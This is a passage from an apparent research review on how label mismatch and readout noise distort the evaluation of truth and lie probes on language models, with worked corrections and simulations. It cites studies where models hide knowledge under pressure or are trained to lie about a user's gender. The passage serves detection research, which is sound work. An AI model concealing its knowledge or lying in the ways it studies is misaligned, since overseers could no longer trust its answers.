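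- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − α)(1 − β). The item marked positive scores higher with a probability equal to the clean AUROC, the value that correct labels would give.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability αβ. The order is reversed, so the probability is 1 minus the clean AUROC.
- Only the positive label is wrong, with probability α(1 − β). Both items are really negative, so the chance is 0.5.
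- Only the negative label is wrong, with probability (1 − α)β. Both are really positive, and the chance is again 0.5.

Adding these up gives:

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (clean AUROC − 0.5)

Balanced accuracy shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor. Since the factor doesn't depend on the probe, wrong labels of this kind make the difference between two probes smaller but don't change which one is better, at least with enough data. Menon and colleagues show that this doesn't hold in general for other weighted combinations of a classifier's two error rates.

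The rates α and β are error rates within each labeled group, so one of them can be high when a class is rare, even if the labeler is accurate overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are lies. A labeler catches all of them but also marks 5% of the 900 honest replies as lies. Of the 145 replies marked as lies, 45 are honest, so α is 0.31, although the labeler was right about 95.5% of all replies. Scored against these labels, a perfect lie probe would have an AUROC of about 0.84.

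In general, α and β can't be recovered from the mislabeled data alone. Menon and colleagues show how to estimate them, under extra assumptions, from the range of probabilities that a classifier assigns. For example, if even the most clear-cut true statements have only a 90% chance of being labeled "true", then about 10% of true statements are probably mislabeled. This method would underestimate how often the labels differ from the model's beliefs. The most clear-cut statements tend to be famous facts, which the model rarely gets wrong, so the method would miss mismatches on obscure facts.

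### An audit of lie labels

In an appendix to *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving audit the lie labels in one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. There, models answer multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. If a model answers a question correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the prompt stresses the potential for harm, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie, on the assumption that the model is hiding what it knows.

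The researchers asked a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, whether it agreed with the answer key. For replies from Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed on 34% of those labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If every disagreement were a wrong label, α would be 0.34 and β would be 0.13. A perfect lie probe would then have an AUROC of:

0.5 + (1 − 0.34 − 0.13) × 0.5 = 0.765

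A perfect probe would get an AUROC of about 0.77, and a very good probe that gets 0.90 with correct labels would get 0.71. If only half of the disagreements in each group were wrong labels, the perfect probe would get 0.88.

It isn't clear how many of them were. The checker can be wrong about such technical questions. In a related dataset by other researchers, it flagged only one label as plainly incorrect, and Cooney and colleagues thought that label was right. But it flagged 30% of the WMDP questions themselves as faulty, because the marked answer was wrong, several answers were defensible or none was correct. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

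More importantly, the checker judged the answer key, not Llama's beliefs. Suppose the key lists B, the right answer is C, and the model believes B. If it answers B under harmless phrasings and C under pressure, the second answer deserves the label "lie" even though the key is wrong, because the model believes C is false. Consistent answers to harmless questions are decent evidence of belief whether or not the key is right, so many of the disputed labels may be correct. The checker would also miss the opposite mistake, where the key is right but the label is wrong because the model merely guessed.

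Still, some of the disagreements probably point to bad labels. An unsure model easily changes its answer for reasons unrelated to deception, and models may well be unsure about questions with faulty answer keys. That would also help explain why the checker disputed more of the lies than of the honest replies. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how the disputes affect results. The 0.77 is a calculation of how much damage wrong labels could do, not an estimate of the actual damage.

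Belief labels are even harder to verify for models that researchers have trained to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues tested several models trained to treat the user as a man or as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. They questioned the models indirectly, for example by asking them to translate a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. Such a model may have no firm belief to conceal, in which case labeling its denial a lie is a mistake.

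### When the model's mistakes cluster

The corrections treat wrong labels as random or, for AUROC, as random within each labeled group. But models tend to make mistakes about obscure subjects and plausible falsehoods, and a probe may also behave differently on statements of these kinds.

Suppose half of a test set is well known and half obscure. Within each half, the probe's errors are independent of the model's mistakes:

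| | Well-known half | Obscure half | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matches the truth (q) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Probe reads the belief correctly | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The correction works in each half but gives 0.84 instead of 0.75 for the whole set. On obscure statements, the model and the probe are both wrong more often, so their errors cancel more often than the overall averages imply. Correcting each half separately fixes this but makes the estimate unstable again. With 200 obscure statements, the 95% interval for that half runs from 0.25 to 0.95.

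Plausible falsehoods can bias the correction in the other direction. Suppose a model believes 20 plausible falsehoods in a set of 100 statements and is right about the other 80, and the probe responds partly to plausibility. The probe scores the 20 falsehoods as true, which matches the model's belief, and it identifies the belief correctly on 64 of the other 80. Its accuracy against belief is 0.84, its observed accuracy is 0.64, and the corrected value is only 0.73. The 0.84 may itself overstate how well the probe detects belief, because the probe might have scored the 20 falsehoods as true whatever the model believed.

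*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to false claims that people in some past era believed, and notes that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of the model's belief on such plausible-sounding falsehoods. A separate probe, trained to distinguish era-believed statements from era-false ones, pointed in a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's. This suggests the two properties are distinct in the activations, but it doesn't show what determines the truth probe's score on any particular claim.

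Statistical theory helps only partly. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes that when the chance of a wrong label varies arbitrarily from item to item, recovering the clean probabilities of individual items requires additional structure. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove a more encouraging result about training in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item, any method that converges on the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges on the best one for the clean labels. They prove a similar result for AUROC under a broad class of errors.

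These results describe what happens as the amount of data grows, but a linear probe may be too simple to reach the best classifier with any amount of data. If most labels for some recognizable kind of statement contradict the model's beliefs, as they could for popular misconceptions, a classifier that fits the labels will get those beliefs wrong.

### Training on mismatched labels

Mismatched labels also affect the probe itself if researchers train on them. When the mismatches are random, the main effect is that training requires more data. The simplest probe's weights are the average activations for statements marked true minus those for statements marked false. Random wrong labels mix some of each group into the other. If α and β are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups, this multiplies the expected difference by 1 − α − β but leaves its direction the same. Researchers then need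 about 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many statements to estimate the difference equally well. With 20% wrong labels in each group, that is 2.8 times as many.

Systematic mismatches change the direction. As a simple illustration, suppose activations contain one feature for what the model believes and another for what sounds plausible to people, each either +1 or −1. The two features agree on half of the statements, where the labels match both, and conflict on the other half. Now compare two ways in which 25% of all labels could contradict the model's beliefs:

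- **Random mismatches.** The 25% are spread evenly over all statements. The probe's weights are then 1 for belief and 0 for plausibility.
- **Systematic mismatches.** Where the features conflict, half of the labels follow plausibility. The probe's weights are then 1 for belief and 1 for plausibility.

The second probe scores zero whenever belief and plausibility conflict, so its score doesn't show what the model believes in the cases where a truth probe would be most useful. If the training labels agreed with plausibility in slightly more of these conflicts, the probe's score would match plausibility in all of them.

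Labels based on human judgment are the most likely source of this problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) warned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that models trained to imitate people may reproduce human errors, and that models trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters can't detect. A probe trained on human labels could fail in the same way, by learning to predict what people would accept. This failure would matter most when a model knows more than the people labeling its statements.

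Burns and colleagues proposed training probes without labels, by searching for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, this method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. But people also tend to reject the negation of whatever they accept, so consistency alone can't guarantee that the direction represents the model's belief rather than popular opinion. The method's accuracy was also measured against truth labels, so it has the same upper limit as any other probe's.

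*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how badly a probe can fail when two labels coincide in training. In its experiments, a model's action matches the truth when it deals with an ally and is the opposite of the truth when it deals with a rival. The truth and action labels are identical on ally trials, so training a probe for truth on those trials alone is the same calculation as training one for action. At the final layer, the resulting probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, which is almost perfectly backward. A probe also trained on rival trials with truth labels reached 1.000, though it had about twice as many examples. In two other setups, probes trained only on ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. A probe trained on coinciding labels therefore may or may not learn the intended feature.

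Labels can also be too coarse, because a statement marked "false" may be one the model rejects, believes or has no view on. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied a similar mixture in mathematics problems. Some wrong solutions were "near misses" that could still have been rescued at every point they checked, while others contained a step after which recovery was very unlikely. On the larger model, a probe trained only on whether the final answer was right scored a solution with such a step above a near miss with probability 0.76. Another probe on the same activations, trained partly on how often the model succeeded when it restarted from intermediate steps, did so with probability 0.40. The training procedures differed in other ways too, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

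### Belief labels

Researchers can instead label statements by what the model believes, using its answers to neutral questions. This replaces label mismatch with sampling error, which they can reduce by taking more samples. For facts on which the model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time, taking 25 samples instead of five cuts the share of wrong belief labels from 32% to 15%. With balanced classes, that raises the measured AUROC of a perfect probe from 0.68 to about 0.85.

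More samples cannot remove a bias that comes from the prompt. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, describe a related problem in image classification, where some training methods replace doubtful human labels with the model's own predictions. On one dataset, among the images whose labels the method rated most trustworthy, the replacement matched the human label 99.7% of the time but was correct for only 74.7% of the images, because the model had learned the labelers' mistakes. The analogy is loose, because a language model's answers are more relevant to its own beliefs than an image model's predictions are to the truth. But it still makes sense to follow Fan and Li's main advice and check each label separately, because evidence that one label is unreliable doesn't make its replacement reliable.

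When a model plays a character, researchers also have to decide whether to label its replies by the character's beliefs or the ordinary assistant's. von Klinski and colleagues used the assistant's beliefs, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, even if it is fully in character. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users receive the same false information either way. Cooney and colleagues point out that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case their definition doesn't count the reply as a lie. The same reply can therefore have opposite belief labels in two careful studies, and more sampling can't settle which is right.

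### Training only on known facts

If a model knows all the facts in the training set, truth labels and belief labels are the same. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tried to train only on facts the model knew, which they called "knowledge-aware probing". They kept only questions that the model's greedy answer got right, used that answer as the positive example, and sampled at a high temperature until they got a wrong answer to use as the negative example. This gave 2,000 training questions for each model. They also chose relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, so few of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses. The argument for this approach is mainly intuitive, since they did not test how much worse the alternatives are.

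Training a probe only on facts the model knows solves the problem in training but not in testing. The probe may not work on facts the model knows poorly, and scoring it against truth labels will still count the model's mistakes as probe errors. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, offer some evidence that probes transfer to harder questions. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to recover the correct answers from the activations. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those in its training set. The loss is fairly modest, but a harder question isn't necessarily one whose answer the model never learned.

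### Reporting a range

When belief labels aren't available, a researcher can report the corrected score for every plausible q. If other evidence puts q between 0.60 and 0.75, an observed accuracy of 0.58 corresponds to an accuracy against belief between 0.66 and 0.90. If we know only that the model is right more often than not, the accuracy against belief could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1, assuming independence.

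Without the independence assumption, we can still bound the probe's accuracy against belief. The probe's output differs from the truth on 42% of statements, and the model's belief differs from it on a share of 1 − q. The more these two sets of statements overlap, the better the probe matches belief. At q = 0.90, its accuracy against belief must lie between 0.48 and 0.68. At q = 0.60, it could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98. The extremes are unlikely, but a claim that a probe reads beliefs well on such facts needs evidence about which statements the model gets wrong, because the number of mistakes alone is compatible with almost any accuracy.

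## When does dividing by reliability give a trustworthy correction?

A researcher has to measure readout noise before using a reliability correction to remove its effect from an observed correlation. This is harder for a probe than for a school test, where a pupil's score varies between sittings. A language model with fixed weights computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so a fixed probe gives the same score each time. Repeating the measurement would therefore give an estimated reliability of 1.

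To measure the noise, researchers have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the statement, the template around it or the sample of statements used to train the probe. The probe's reliability therefore depends on what they vary. A probe can be very reliable across retrainings but unreliable across paraphrases.

### Replicates and settings

Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding what to average over. A factor is a replicate if the reported result doesn't include its value and its values are interchangeable. It is a setting (they call it a "protocol") if the result includes its value, as in "accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt". Researchers should report each setting separately, decide which factors are settings before they analyze the data, and treat doubtful factors as settings.

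Li and Ni's comparison of language models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, shows how averaging over different settings can mislead. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average over both puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. The opposite mistake, separating two settings that agree, only reduces statistical power.

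Many lie probes depend on a setting that the researcher chooses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, each with a pair of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC between probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training statements. On one set of lies told under pressure, the default pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, and the best alternative they tried, a pair about dishonesty under pressure, gave 0.697. Averaging over prompt pairs would mix probes that detect different things.

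The wording of a follow-up question is closer to a replicate. The probe in *Did you lie?* reads a model's activations as the model answers a question about its previous reply. Versions that asked about lying, honesty and truthfulness had median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, and the best version varied by model. We could reasonably treat these wordings as replicates for a claim about follow-up questions in general. But the main results use only "Did you lie?", so the wording is a setting in those results.

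Paraphrases of the statement itself are the most obvious replicates. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) compares equivalent prompts to the parallel forms of a psychological test, which should give the same person similar scores. But paraphrases aren't always interchangeable with the original. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes honesty probes with AUROCs of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. An average over an original question and its paraphrase would describe neither case. Researchers can avoid this by training the probe on several wordings, or by drawing all the test replicates from newly written paraphrases.

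Retraining a linear probe with a new random seed often reveals almost no noise. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), which studies networks trained on the board game Othello, refitting a linear probe with six to ten seeds changed its performance by at most 0.0007. The seed matters little because fitting a linear probe usually has a single best solution, which the computer finds from almost any starting point. Retraining on a new sample of statements is a better way to measure training noise.

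A probe's results depend more on the random seed when the test data differ from the training data. For 10 of the 11 models in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the standard deviation of a probe's AUROC across seeds was below 0.02, but it reached about 0.20 in some transfers to another dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also reports more variation between seeds under larger shifts in the data, for Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier. Variation between seeds could also be larger for obscure facts if they are unusual inputs for a probe trained on famous ones.

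These figures describe how much a probe's overall performance varies, while reliability concerns its scores for individual statements. Two retrained probes can have the same AUROC and still classify different statements as true.

### Estimating reliability

Suppose a researcher reads each statement K times, for example in K paraphrases. The intraclass correlation estimates reliability by comparing two quantities. W is the variance among the readings of one statement, averaged over statements. B is K times the variance of the statements' mean scores. If the readings were pure noise, B and W would be equal on average. Any stable differences between statements make B larger. The estimates are:

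reliability of one reading = (B − W) ÷ [B + (K − 1) × W]

reliability of the mean of K readings = 1 − W ÷ B

With two paraphrases per statement, W = 0.7 and B = 1.3, the estimated reliability is (1.3 − 0.7) ÷ (1.3 + 0.7) = 0.30 for a single reading and 1 − 0.7 ÷ 1.3 = 0.46 for the mean of two readings.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, connects the two values. If one reading has reliability ρ, then:

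reliability of the mean of K readings = Kρ ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

Li and Ni's data on question difficulty show how much averaging can help. They asked 15 models the same ARC-Easy questions in 32 prompt configurations that varied the instructions, answer order and number of solved examples. A single configuration gave a reliability of at most 0.65. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.34, and averaging all 32 configurations raised it to 0.94. For two very small models that were close to guessing, the reliability of one configuration was 0.04. A model that guesses has few stable differences in difficulty between questions to measure, so its reliability would be low even with ordinary noise.

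This version of the intraclass correlation treats every change between readings as noise, even when a paraphrase raises all scores by the same amount. If every statement appears in the same set of templates, such a shift doesn't affect how the statements compare within a template. Li and Ni therefore use a second version, which removes shared shifts, when reliability is itself the result they are reporting. They use the simpler version for corrections because its distribution is known exactly when the noise is normally distributed.

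### How much of the fall is readout noise?

Spearman's correction inverts the attenuation formula. If a researcher treats the truth labels as exact, the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the probe's reliability and does not adjust for any label mismatch.

As an invented example, suppose a probe's scores correlate with the truth at 0.72 on well-known facts, where their reliability is 0.8, and at 0.20 on poorly known facts, where it is 0.3. The corrected correlations are:

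well-known facts: 0.72 ÷ √0.8 = 0.805

poorly known facts: 0.20 ÷ √0.3 = 0.365

Correcting for reliability shrinks the gap between well-known and poorly known facts from 0.52 to 0.44, so readout noise explains about 15% of the gap. If noise were the only problem, the probe would have scored about 0.44 on poorly known facts (0.805 × √0.3), but it scored 0.20.

The figure of 15% answers a specific question, which is how much smaller the fall would be without any noise on either kind of fact. Other reasonable questions have different answers:

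- If the scores on poorly known facts were as reliable as those on well-known facts, their correlation would be 0.33, and the fall would be 24% smaller.
- If the scores on well-known facts were as unreliable as those on poorly known facts, their correlation would drop from 0.72 to 0.44. That drop is 54% of the observed fall.

The answers differ because noise shrinks a correlation proportionally, so it lowers a high correlation by more than a low one. A researcher who reports a single percentage should say which comparison it refers to. The reason reliability fell also matters, because reliability can fall when the stable differences between statements shrink, even if noise hasn't increased.

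### Averaging instead of dividing

A researcher can also reduce the noise directly by averaging the scores for several paraphrases before computing the correlation. In the same example, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

| Readings averaged | Reliability, well-known facts | Correlation, well-known facts | Reliability, poorly known facts | Correlation, poorly known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
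| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Averaging eight readings raises the reliability on poorly known facts from 0.30 to 0.77 and the correlation from 0.20 to 0.32, which is most of the way to the noise-free value. Averaging doesn't divide by an estimated reliability, so it can't produce an impossible result. Running a model on seven more paraphrases usually takes little compute, so researchers who can do it should probably try it before considering a correction.

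### Impossible correlations

Spearman's formula assumes that we know the reliabilities. In practice we estimate them, and a small error in a small reliability can change the result a lot. For example, estimating a reliability as 0.04 instead of 0.01 halves the corrected value, because the formula divides by the square root of the reliability.

Li and Ni demonstrate this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They computed two scores for how hard each training image is for a neural network. One measures the size of the network's error early in training, and the other how much its confidence in the right class fluctuates during training. Within each class, they correlated the two scores across about 500 images, averaged over two training runs, and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes. The largest was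 about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and some were negative, which happens when B is smaller than W by chance.

Estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs, rather than the same two, doesn't solve this problem. Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the correction is still infinite among cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive.

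Suppose an estimated reliability lands between 0.05 and 0.10 in 1% of studies. If its probability near zero is proportional to the width of the interval, it lands between 0.025 and 0.05 in 0.5% of studies, between 0.0125 and 0.025 in 0.25%, and so on. Each interval is half as likely as the one before, but the square of the corrected correlation is twice as large there, because we divide by half the reliability. Every interval therefore adds the same amount to the average square, and there are infinitely many intervals, so the average is infinite. This happens even if only one reliability is estimated, so treating the truth labels as exact wouldn't help.

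The practical danger is smaller than "infinite" suggests, because if the true reliability is above zero, reliability estimates close to zero become exponentially rarer as the number of units grows. The problem is serious for small samples with low reliability, which fairly describes many possible test sets of obscure facts.

Cutting off impossible corrected correlations at 1 and −1 makes the error finite but not small. One simulation used 50 units and a true correlation of 0.4, and each measurement was the mean of three readings and had reliability 0.2. The cut-off correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

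### Correcting only when the data allow it

Li and Ni's alternative works as follows:

1. Test whether each estimated reliability is significantly above zero, at a significance level of 0.1.
2. If either one fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say that the correction was declined.
3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability. With normally distributed data, each bound is at or above the true reliability 90% of the time.
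4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut off the result at 1 or −1 if necessary.

Dividing by an upper bound on reliability gives a smaller correction than dividing by the estimate itself. The test also limits the correction, which can multiply the correlation by at most 2.12 with 50 units and three readings each.

The table gives mean squared errors from their simulations. The true correlation is 0.4 except in the last row, and the reliability of the three-reading mean is 0.2.

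| Simulation | Uncorrected | Spearman's correction, cut off at ±1 | Li and Ni's procedure | Share of runs declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 units (base case) | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 units | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 units | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 50 units, true correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |

With 500 units, the procedure cuts the error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50, it makes no correction in 87% of runs and is about as accurate as leaving the correlation uncorrected, which is much better than Spearman's correction but still not good. When the true correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.2, the uncorrected value is about 0.08 on average, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the two quantities are unrelated. A confidence interval makes the uncertainty clearer. In Li and Ni's simulations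 at this reliability, one type of interval for the true correlation had an average width of 1.9, almost the full range from −1 to 1.

The last row shows a case where caution increases the error. Another method, which uses simulated data to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities, had an error of 0.29 there. Li and Ni don't claim that their procedure is optimal.

We can apply the same steps to the invented probe. Suppose the researcher has 50 poorly known statements and averages the probe's readings on three paraphrases of each. The mean reading has an estimated reliability of 0.56 and a correlation with the truth of 0.27. The reliability estimate passes the test because it exceeds the threshold of 0.26 for this design, and its upper bound is 0.69. Dividing the correlation by the square root of that bound gives 0.33, while Spearman's correction gives 0.37. If the reliability estimate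 had been 0.25, the researcher would have had to report the uncorrected correlation of 0.27 or collect more data.

### When two readings share an error

Spearman's correction requires independent errors. This is a reasonable assumption for probe scores and truth labels from a database, because the database doesn't depend on how the researcher phrased the statement. It is less reasonable for probe scores and output margins, or any other two measurements from the same model. If a clumsy paraphrase lowers the probe score and also makes the model less likely to answer "yes", the probe score and output margin will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

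Suppose both measurements have reliability ρ, and their errors correlate at c. Then:

corrected correlation = true correlation + c × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

The correction enlarges the shared error along with the real association, especially when reliability is low. With an error correlation of 0.3, the shared error adds 0.075 to the corrected correlation at a reliability of 0.8 and 0.70 at a reliability of 0.3. If the true correlation is 0.20 on both kinds of fact, the corrected value would be about 0.28 on well-known facts and 0.90 on poorly known ones. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the probe tracks the model's answers almost perfectly on poorly known facts, when most of that correlation comes from wording effects shared by the probe and the answers.

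Li and Ni found this kind of increase in simulation. They averaged two training runs, each with a reliability of 0.5, so the averages had a reliability of 0.67. Errors that correlated at 0.3 within a run added 0.15 to the corrected correlation, as the formula predicts, and errors that correlated at 0.6 added 0.29. The increase halved each time the number of runs doubled.

The remedy for shared errors is to take the two measurements from different replicates. For all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, Li and Ni correlated one difficulty score from one training run with the other score from a second run, and estimated the reliabilities from two further runs. Dividing by reliability raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. When they took both scores from the same runs, the corrected correlation was 0.94. Nobody knows the true correlation for these images, but shared errors would make the same-run figure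 higher, as it was here. A probe study could do the same by computing probe scores on one set of paraphrases and output margins on another.

The replicates of a single measurement can also share errors. If one rewriting prompt produces all the paraphrases, or every probe is trained on the same small dataset, the replicates may all be wrong in the same way. The intraclass correlation counts such errors as stable differences between statements, so the estimated reliability is too high and the correction is too small.

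### A correction in practice

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* shows how much a corrected correlation can depend on easily overlooked choices. In its experiments, one model labels texts according to a prompt, and a second model tries to work out the prompt from the labels. To test whether prompts that the second model can recover well also produce more accurate labels, the researchers correlated recovery with accuracy across versions of each prompt, then corrected for noise in both.

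To estimate the reliabilities, they split the data in half and correlated the results from the two halves. For peer reviews this gave 0.66 for recovery and 0.51 for accuracy. These values describe measurements that use half the data, while the observed correlation of 0.498 used all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula with K = 2 converts them to 0.80 and 0.68. The choice between the two pairs of values changes the answer considerably:

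| Type of text | Observed correlation | Corrected with half-data reliabilities | Corrected with full-data reliabilities | 95% interval for the full-data version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| Code reviews | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Press releases | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.88 |

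The full-data version is the consistent one, because its reliabilities refer to the same amount of data as the correlation. An earlier version of the paper's table mixed the two, using half-data values for code reviews and press releases and full-data values for peer reviews and mathematics. For code reviews, the full-data correction falls within the range the researchers had predicted, 0.37 to 0.51, while the half-data correction falls outside it. For peer reviews, the half-data correction exceeded 1 in 42% of resamples.

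The researchers took an important precaution against shared errors by measuring recovery and accuracy on different documents. But no reliability correction can fix a biased selection of data. The mathematics result covers only 14 criteria, which the researchers kept because the labels were accurate enough. Across all 46 criteria, the observed correlation was 0.03. Correcting the correlation for the 14 criteria from 0.35 to 0.56 makes the relationship look stronger, but it doesn't address the more important question of whether the relationship exists outside those criteria.

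### Using the method on honesty probes

Li and Ni studied image difficulty, benchmark scores and image embeddings, but not honesty probes. Their procedure could be useful for probes if several conditions hold.

The replicates must leave the model's belief unchanged. This is harder to ensure for poorly known facts, because a paraphrase that mentions "the Danish painter" may help the model recall something the original wording didn't. The probe would then correctly register a changed belief, but the correction would treat the change in score as noise.

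The reliability and the correlation must also be estimated from the same kind of facts. In the invented example, using the reliability for well-known facts to correct the correlation for poorly known ones would give 0.22 instead of 0.37. Estimating reliability separately for each group leaves fewer statements per estimate, which makes Li and Ni's test more likely to fail. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with human questionnaires, where the results for short subscales depend on the minimum reliability required to include a subscale. It corrects only the human data because the language models have no comparable measurement error.

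The guarantees for the upper bounds assume that the stable scores and the noise are both normally distributed and that the noise is equally large for every unit. Scores from a good truth probe form two clusters, one for true statements and one for false ones, so the stable scores are not normally distributed. Noise may also vary with the score. In Li and Ni's simulations, strongly unequal noise reduced the coverage of a 90% bound to between 79 and 84%. Researchers can check whether noise varies with the score by correlating each statement's mean score with the variance of its readings, and they can resample the statements to get a safer bound.

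Finally, the reliability must match the measure of performance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a measurement can reproduce the sizes of its values fairly well even when it reproduces their order poorly. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, estimated how much individual actions contributed to an AI agent's success by re-running the agent many times from 172 points, then repeated the estimates with new random seeds. The two sets of estimates had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of 0.33.

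Dividing an AUROC by the square root of a reliability makes no sense, because an AUROC of 0.60 at a reliability of 0.3 would become 1.10, above the maximum of 1. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance among true and false statements, a researcher can instead convert the AUROC to a standard normal value, divide that by the square root of the within-class reliability, and convert back. At a within-class reliability of 0.3, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to 0.253, which becomes 0.463 after division and converts back to an AUROC of 0.68.

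## Can errors-in-variables methods recover a belief from several noisy readings?

A reliability correction adjusts a single correlation. Errors-in-variables methods model the measurement error as part of the analysis, so researchers can correct regression slopes or estimate a belief they never observe. Each method relies on an assumption about where the error comes from, and readings from one network often violate that assumption.

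### Which variable carries the error?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly a model's belief in a statement affects the confidence it expresses about that statement. The belief is hidden, so they use a truth probe's score as the predictor and the expressed confidence as the outcome. If the true slope is 2 and the score's reliability is 0.5, readout noise halves the observed slope to 1. If the probe's score were the outcome instead, random readout noise wouldn't bias the slope, just as random noise in probe accuracy doesn't bias the slope in the plot of probe accuracy against measured knowledge.

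This holds only for continuous outcomes. If the researcher converts a noisy outcome to "yes" or "no", the noise puts some cases on the wrong side of the threshold. If 10% of the true "yes" labels and 10% of the true "no" labels are flipped, a slope of 0.30 becomes 0.24. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) deals with the same problem in predictors. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, note that errors in binary labels are never classical. An error can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so it always depends on the true value.

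For a continuous predictor, the effect on the slope depends on how the error arises:

| Type of error | Definition | Probe example | Effect on a linear slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Reading = belief + noise unrelated to the belief | The score for one randomly chosen paraphrase | Multiplies it by the reliability |
| Berkson | Belief = assigned value + deviation unrelated to that value | Every fact about birthplaces gets the average score for birthplaces | None |
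| Outcome-dependent | Noise is related to the outcome even among equally believed statements | The probe reads activations after the model has worded its answer | Can raise or lower it |

Berkson error is harmless if the group averages are accurate and the groups don't differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Each fact's deviation from its group average then only adds scatter around the line. Outcome-dependent error is the most dangerous kind. A hesitant phrase in an answer can lower both the probe's score and the expressed confidence, which creates a slope even if the belief has no effect.

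### Prediction and explanation

*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) points out that a shrunken slope still gives the best linear prediction of the outcome from the noisy reading. It is wrong only as an estimate of how much the outcome would change if someone changed the underlying quantity.

In the example with a true slope of 2, suppose the belief and the readout noise both have a variance of 1. Predicting expressed confidence from a single score with the shrunken slope of 1 then gives a mean squared error of 2, while the corrected slope of 2 gives an error of 4 because it doubles the noise in every score. Any scatter unrelated to belief adds equally to both errors. The corrected slope predicts worse because it describes how confidence depends on the belief itself, and the prediction has to use a noisy score.

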